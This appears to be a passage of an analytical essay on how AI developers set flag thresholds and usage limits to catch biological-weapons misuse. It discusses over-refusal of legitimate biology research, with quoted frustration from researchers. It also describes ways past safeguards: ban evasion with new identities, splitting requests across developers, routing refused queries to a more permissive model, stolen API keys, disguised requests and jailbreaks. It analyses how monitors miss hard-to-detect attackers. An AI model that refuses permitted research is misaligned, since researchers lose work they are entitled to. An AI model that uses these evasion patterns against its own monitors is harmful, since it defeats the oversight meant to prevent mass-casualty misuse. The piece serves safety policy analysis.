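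US federal law does not require AI companies to report such users. CybersecAsia describes a bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. It is unclear whether a banned user who has not yet harmed anyone would count as an incident. If OpenAI had referred 700 people in a year, police worldwide would have received about two referrals a day, which they could probably have handled. Automatic referral of every flag would be harder to handle, because monitors often flag biologists wrongly.

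### What happens after a ban

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of worrying biological research. It shows that an account can correspond only loosely to a person.

In one case, a platform gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic noticed the platform after a classifier blocked a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned every associated account in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that do not retain data.

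The operator also altered the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to a competitor's more permissive model. When requests are split like this, no single developer sees the whole project. In the earlier example of an attacker who needs 36 answers, a single developer had a 27% chance of reaching its third flag. If the attacker sends half the requests to each of two such developers, the chance that at least one of them reaches a third flag falls to about 11%. Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected AI companies, which helps once someone has found the user. To find such a user by counting flags, developers would need a shared count.

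Another account turned out to be a reseller's relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. A limit on that account would have counted all their requests as one user's. In a cybercrime case, an attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks, so any flags would have counted against the company that owned the key.

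In two cases involving toxins and venoms, Anthropic's stated reason for banning the accounts was that they had evaded its regional restrictions, not that they had made hazardous requests. Its classifiers let most of the work through by design, because they target known weapons capable of mass harm and this was research on new compounds with possible medical uses. It is unclear what rule the same scientists would have broken if they had lived in a supported country.

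The safeguards limited some users. Anthropic's classifiers confined a researcher working on bird flu to its weakest models, which the company thinks provided mainly clerical help. The safeguards only partly stopped a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons. The group split its work across sessions and hid its purpose. Anthropic blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. It had also built simulation software that works without Claude, so the later ban could not undo the progress it had already made.

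Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common misuse is. In a broader check, the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Enforcement can also fail when hazardous requests aren't counted. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 Anthropic contractors worked without biological classifiers because, according to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. The contractors could have made any number of hazardous requests without adding a flag to their records.

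Outside vendors had screened these people, and many of the vendors' checks were too weak to stop even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers to block answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

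Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the missing classifiers raised real-world risk, and its review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about these contractors, but it is little evidence of whether the classifiers are necessary. If one person in a million is an attacker, a group of 50,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing any, so Anthropic would most likely have found nothing even if the classifiers were essential. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said it now thought it more likely that other failures of this kind existed unnoticed.

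### Estimating how many users go unnoticed

A developer's records contain only the people it caught, so it can't tell from them how many it missed. If it bans 300 users, it has missed about three if it catches 99% of those who try to misuse its models, but 700 if it catches 30%. A fall in bans could mean that fewer people are trying or that more of them have found a jailbreak the monitors miss.

A developer could estimate what share of attackers it catches by paying testers to open ordinary accounts and pursue a hazardous project over several weeks, without the enforcement staff knowing. If the staff caught 20 of 40 testers, 300 bans of real attackers would suggest about 600 real attackers in total. The estimate would be too low if real attackers were better at hiding than the testers, but it would be better than assuming that every attacker gets caught. This test would also have exposed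 the contractor problem early, since a tester on that platform would have drawn no response.

Tests like this cannot measure how many attacks the bans prevented. Most people who ask about a weapon would never have built one, and the rest may switch to another company's model or a textbook. Even a developer that knew every user's intentions would have to guess how far each user would have got without a ban.

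Knowing how many hazardous answers each banned user had received before being banned would help developers set a limit. Developers that keep logs can calculate this. If most had received two or three, the limit is probably low enough to stop people before they cause harms that take dozens of answers. If many had received forty, the limit is too high or the monitors are too weak. OpenAI and Anthropic have described banning people after hazardous exchanges, but neither has published this number.

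## Cautious numbers compared with evidence-based ones

If a developer found that most of the users it banned had received only two or three answers, it might consider relaxing its limit. It would need stronger evidence to relax the limit than to tighten it. If one novice in a trial gets dangerously far with ten answers, that shows ten can be enough to do so. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of novices could do the same, researchers would need about 300 participants, all of whom failed.

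Much of the evidence so far can only justify stricter numbers. Capability tests show that each answer contains more help than it used to, which lowers the number of answers sufficient for misuse, and a tester who finds a faster jailbreak lowers the estimated effort needed to evade safeguards. To justify a less restrictive number, a developer needs more detailed threat modelling, trials that limit how many answers people get, or tests of how reliably its monitors catch whole misuse attempts.

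### A useful rate that changes during an attempt

Clymer and colleagues use one useful rate for the whole attempt, set high enough for its busiest stage. In an appendix, they suggest that a developer could use lower rates for the quieter stages.

Suppose a novice's attempt would last 140 days with an unrestricted assistant. At a flat three requests a day, the novice would make 420 requests. If threat modellers found that the novice could use three a day only for the first 28 days, then one a day for 84 days, and one every two days for the last 28, the total would be 84 + 84 + 14 = 182 requests, less than half as many.

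The set of requests that testers try to get answered should contain each stage's requests in the proportions a real attacker would need, so this schedule changes the set. At a flat rate, 20% of the requests come from the first 28 days, compared with 46% on the new schedule. If the early requests are the easiest to disguise, testers will get through the new set faster.

The schedule also changes the useful rate in the uplift model and the patching rule. Under that rule, the developer closes a jailbreak during testing once that jailbreak has supplied as many answers as an attacker could use in a day. The table assumes that each jailbreak takes six hours to find and that the novice works eight hours a day.

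| Useful rate in the uplift model | Answers before a jailbreak closes | Requests | Time spent on evasion | Length of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a day | 3 | 420 | 840 hours | 245 days |
| Varies by stage | 3 | 182 | 364 hours | 186 days |
| Varies by stage | 3 for the first 28 days, then 1 | 182 | 756 hours | 235 days |

A longer attempt means a lower estimate of risk, because more novices give up before the end. The flat rate, which was meant to be cautious, gives the longest attempt because a high useful rate adds evasion time for requests the novice doesn't need (unless the developer also redraws the success curve). Correcting that rate alone shortens the attempt to 186 days and makes the estimate more cautious. Relaxing the patching rule then lengthens it to 235 days, because testers have to find a new jailbreak for every answer after day 28. Making both changes would take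 a good deal of extra threat modelling and raise the original estimate of risk slightly.

The relaxed patching rule is safe only if attackers can't save up their questions and ask several per jailbreak. An attacker who asks the 98 later questions three at a time needs 33 jailbreaks for them instead of 98, which brings the attempt back to about 186 days. The rate for each stage also has to be a maximum, so one request every two days is too low for the last stage if the novice ever makes several in a day.

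A developer can't enforce limits by this schedule because it doesn't know which stage a user has reached. The schedule also doesn't help much during the month that Clymer and colleagues allow for fixing a serious jailbreak. In 30 days, a novice in the middle stage would get 30 answers instead of 90, but a novice who started on the day the jailbreak appeared would still get 86.

### Raising the enforcement threshold

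Evidence about the sufficient total can make a bigger difference, because it affects how many flags a developer can wait for before acting. Suppose the monitors flag half of all hazardous requests, the model answers every request, and attackers make all their requests within a month. Suppose also that the developer will accept at most 1% of attackers reaching the sufficient total before it acts.

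If 12 answers are enough to cause harm, the developer has to act on the second flag. By the binomial formula given earlier, an attacker has a 0.3% chance of making 12 requests with fewer than two flags, but a 1.9% chance of making them with fewer than three. If evidence shows that harm takes at least 60 answers, the developer can wait for the 21st flag, since only 0.7% of attackers would make 60 requests with fewer than 21 flags.

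A biologist who averages one false flag a month has a 26% chance of reaching the lower threshold in a given month and almost no chance of reaching the higher one. Out of 10,000 such biologists, about 2,600 would reach the lower threshold each month and none the higher one.

The evidence for a threshold of 21 would have to be extremely strong, though. If 12 answers are enough to cause harm, that threshold catches nobody, because 12 requests can't produce 21 flags. To stay within its 1% limit, the developer must be about 99.7% sure that 12 answers are not enough, and nobody has published evidence that strong. A threshold of 21 would be too high even under Anthropic's estimate of dozens, because if harm takes 36 answers, the developer would catch only 20% of attackers in time.

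A developer who is less sure can still raise the threshold a little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 12 answers are enough to cause harm and a 90% chance that it takes 60. With a threshold of four, the developer should expect 0.7% of attackers to get through, and the biologist has a 1.9% chance of reaching the threshold in a month. This small increase gives honest users most of the benefit. Raising the threshold to 21 would barely help the biologist further, and would leave the developer with no protection if 12 answers were enough.

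### Attackers whom the monitors keep missing

These calculations give every hazardous request an independent 50% chance of being flagged. If even one attacker in fifty can disguise requests so that they are never flagged, the developer can't meet its 1% limit at any threshold.

Smaller differences in detection rates between attackers also matter. For example, monitors might flag 80% of the requests from half the attackers and 20% from the rest, which still averages 50%. The table includes the attackers who are harder to detect.

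| Flags before the developer acts | Attackers missed if 12 answers are enough | Attackers missed if harm takes 60 | Hard-to-detect attackers missed if harm takes 60 | Biologists who reach the threshold in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | Almost none | Almost none | 26% |
| 4 | 7.3% | Almost none | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 21 | 100% | 0.7% | 99.5% | Almost none |

With a threshold of 21, the developer would miss nearly all the hard-to-detect attackers, and therefore about half of all attackers, even though it was right that harm takes 60 answers. With a threshold of four, it would miss one in a thousand hard-to-detect attackers. A low threshold therefore protects the developer against mistakes about detection as well as mistakes about how many answers harm takes.

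Detection can also fail for everyone at once. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. Neither a threshold of two nor a threshold of 21 would have helped, because there would have been no flags to count.

### The case for caution

One reason to set a cautious limit is that a developer can lift a mistaken ban but can't undo a pandemic. Anthropic cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and reduced the world's economic output by $13.8 trillion. If a looser limit raised the yearly chance of such an event by one in a million, the expected economic cost would be about $14 million a year. Anthropic also argues that rare catastrophes give few early warnings, so a developer can't wait for signs that its safeguards are failing before adjusting them.

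There is also little data. No published trial has varied the number of answers, and Brent and McKelvey warn that inadequate benchmarks can give a false sense of security.

Models also improve while researchers are collecting the evidence. If a trial takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish, the developer has probably replaced the tested model by the time the results appear. Anthropic had this problem in 2025, when it introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon, but test scores had risen to the point where it could no longer confidently rule this out.

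### The case against too much caution

Researchers lose the most from strict limits. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which tests how AI agents handle risky and legitimate biology tasks, argues that models which refuse first disrupt legitimate work. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who was using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate, and only a narrow set of information and capabilities needs protecting.

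Lost research can also lead to deaths, although nobody can identify the victims. In February 2026 Anthropic considered whether to extend its strongest biological safeguards to cover the invention of entirely new weapons. It worried about slowing beneficial research, and was unsure whether any way of reducing the risk to a very low level would be worth the downsides for society.

Clymer and colleagues recommend conservative choices but warn that overly conservative evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Too many alarms can also make people less careful. A reviewer who has to check 2,600 biologists a month to find one attacker will be tempted to dismiss each case quickly.

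Caution also compounds when a developer applies it to every input. Suppose a developer estimates risk by multiplying five uncertain factors, and sets each one at its 90th percentile, a value it thinks has only a 10% chance of being too low. If the factors are log-normal and about equally uncertain, with independent errors, the product is at about its 99.8th percentile. The release might then fail a far stricter test than the developer intended. For 90% confidence in the final estimate, the developer could have set each factor at about its 72nd percentile.

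If the errors in the five factors are independent, there is reason to be cautious about the final estimate instead of every input. But if the same experts supplied all five factors and underestimated how quickly models would improve, all five could be too low together, and being cautious about each input would be worthwhile.

### Anthropic's refusal to set a number

In 2025 Anthropic's policy required its safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The company explained in its May report why it didn't turn this requirement into a number. It said nobody had yet shown empirically that AI could help individuals make and use biological or similar weapons, so it could not confidently say how likely a catastrophe was or how much damage to expect.

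Anthropic instead adopted a qualitative standard and measured success partly against the past. When it first made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it promised to change that. It rejected stricter interpretations, such as guarding against every conceivable path or making safeguards 100% effective, because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits.

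Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their equations are a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, as long as developers treat the results cautiously when a decision depends on the details. Jackson and colleagues, who also favour quantitative thresholds, want developers to update them as new evidence arrives.

Anthropic's objection is convincing for the total risk. Any estimate of how many people will attempt a biological attack next year is largely guesswork, and a dollar figure could make it look like a measurement. But a developer changing a limit has to compare two versions of the same system, and much of the guesswork cancels out. If an attacker needs 12 answers and the developer raises its threshold from two flags to four, the share of attackers it misses rises from 0.3% to 7.3%. That is about 23 times as many, however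 many attempts there are each year.

A developer can't compare two limits without any numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Nobody outside the company can tell whether that rating would change if its monitors missed twice as many attackers. Anthropic does use numbers for parts of the problem, such as how often it expects a public jailbreak to be available, so it could presumably publish such a comparison without claiming to know the total risk.

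### When a developer can relax a number

Before raising a limit, a developer should check whether it can help honest users in a safer way. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and passed to a weaker model. The company expected many false alarms, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the rules for the classifier that flagged these queries, and retrained it. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology queries went to the weaker model after the change.

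Anthropic moved the line between allowed and blocked requests but did not announce a change to any flag threshold. Reducing false flags, however, helps honest users in much the same way as raising the threshold. If the biologist's false flags also fell by 85%, the chance of reaching two in a month would drop from 26% to 1%. The developer could then leave the threshold at two without having to prove that harm takes 60 answers.

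Professional researchers may have gained less, because Fable 5 still blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. A developer can relax the limits for them after checking who they are. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life-science researchers to apply for advanced capabilities through a verification programme. Anthropic had earlier allowed one major life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers. The risk from each exemption depends on the vetting, but the developer doesn't have to relax the limits for every anonymous user.

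If a developer still wants to raise the number for everyone, it needs evidence about the system it will release. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its large red-teaming exercises had tested earlier classifiers. The ones it deployed were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they might have been easier to get round. Capability tests can also mislead. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement about chemical and biological risk, recommends giving the model more computing power during tests, or justifying the amount used. A model tested with too little computing power could look less helpful than it is, and the developer would then overestimate how many answers an attacker needs.

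The evidence also has to support the new number at the pessimistic end of the plausible range, and it should include results from testers who work through entire misuse attempts.

Someone outside the company should check the reasoning behind a limit, because the company earns more if the limit is permissive. The review of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic's assessment relied largely on subjective evidence. It also found that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although the company had arranged outside reviews for several other risks. Subjective evidence may be the best available, but relying on it makes a second opinion more valuable.

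The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since nobody would adopt strict rules that could never be loosened. But thezvi wants a much higher bar for such changes than companies apply now, especially when a release is pending, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to disregard a rule. A developer could reduce this temptation by deciding before the trial what evidence would justify a higher limit.

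A developer may also want to relax a limit because the same help has become available elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe. Security scanners now detect Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new, and a developer could reasonably stop counting requests about the flaw.

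The argument is weaker when "elsewhere" means a competitor's model. Anthropic's February report distinguishes between the risk its models add to the risk already posed by other companies' models and the risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. If each developer relaxed its limits because the others would answer anyway, no single decision would add much risk, but attackers could soon get help from all of them.

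### When to tighten it again

A relaxed threshold depends on the conditions under which the developer justified it, and the most predictable change in those conditions is a stronger model. Suppose the developer had good evidence that harm takes 60 answers and set its threshold at 21 flags. If one answer from a new model helps a user as much as three from the old one, 20 answers are enough to cause harm, and the developer has to act on the fifth flag to stay within its 1% limit.

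A public jailbreak can have the same effect. If harm still takes 60 answers but a new disguise reduces the share of requests the classifier flags from 50% to 20%, the threshold again has to fall from 21 to 5. If the disguise hides every request, no threshold will work, and the developer has to fix the classifier or restrict access.

A new path to harm can invalidate an evidence-based limit. If a developer based its limit on how many requests novices would need, it may later find evidence that trained biologists or AI agents could do the same harm with far fewer. The developer should then return to its most cautious limit until it has studied the new path.

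Anthropic's May 2025 report listed changes of this kind that the company would watch for, including changes in how long an attacker needs access to a model, how many potential attackers there are and how complex the path to harm is. The company also said it would look for signs that universal jailbreaks were worth more to buyers than the rewards it offered for reporting them. If a change could materially weaken its case, a designated officer would investigate and take appropriate action within 30 days.

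Thirty days is too long to keep a relaxed threshold if an attacker can collect 90 answers in that time and needs 60 to cause harm. The developer could restore the old threshold on the day it learned of the change and investigate afterwards. This only requires changing a setting, whereas retraining a classifier takes longer and can have side effects. In one of Anthropic's tests, training on variations of known jailbreaks reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to about 0.5%, but the share of harmless questions blocked in a set of hard biology problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

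A developer that relaxes its limit can restore the old one promptly only if it notices that something has changed. In 2025 Anthropic described slower monitoring, done after the model answers, as a possible way to spot jailbreaks in real use and measure how often people find them. By February 2026 it had given this work less priority because the results hadn't been actionable enough. It still had its reward programme, with more than 100 active participants a month, and dark web searches for jailbreaks by outside firms. But neither measures how many users are getting hazardous answers undetected, and the developer needs to know whether that number is rising.
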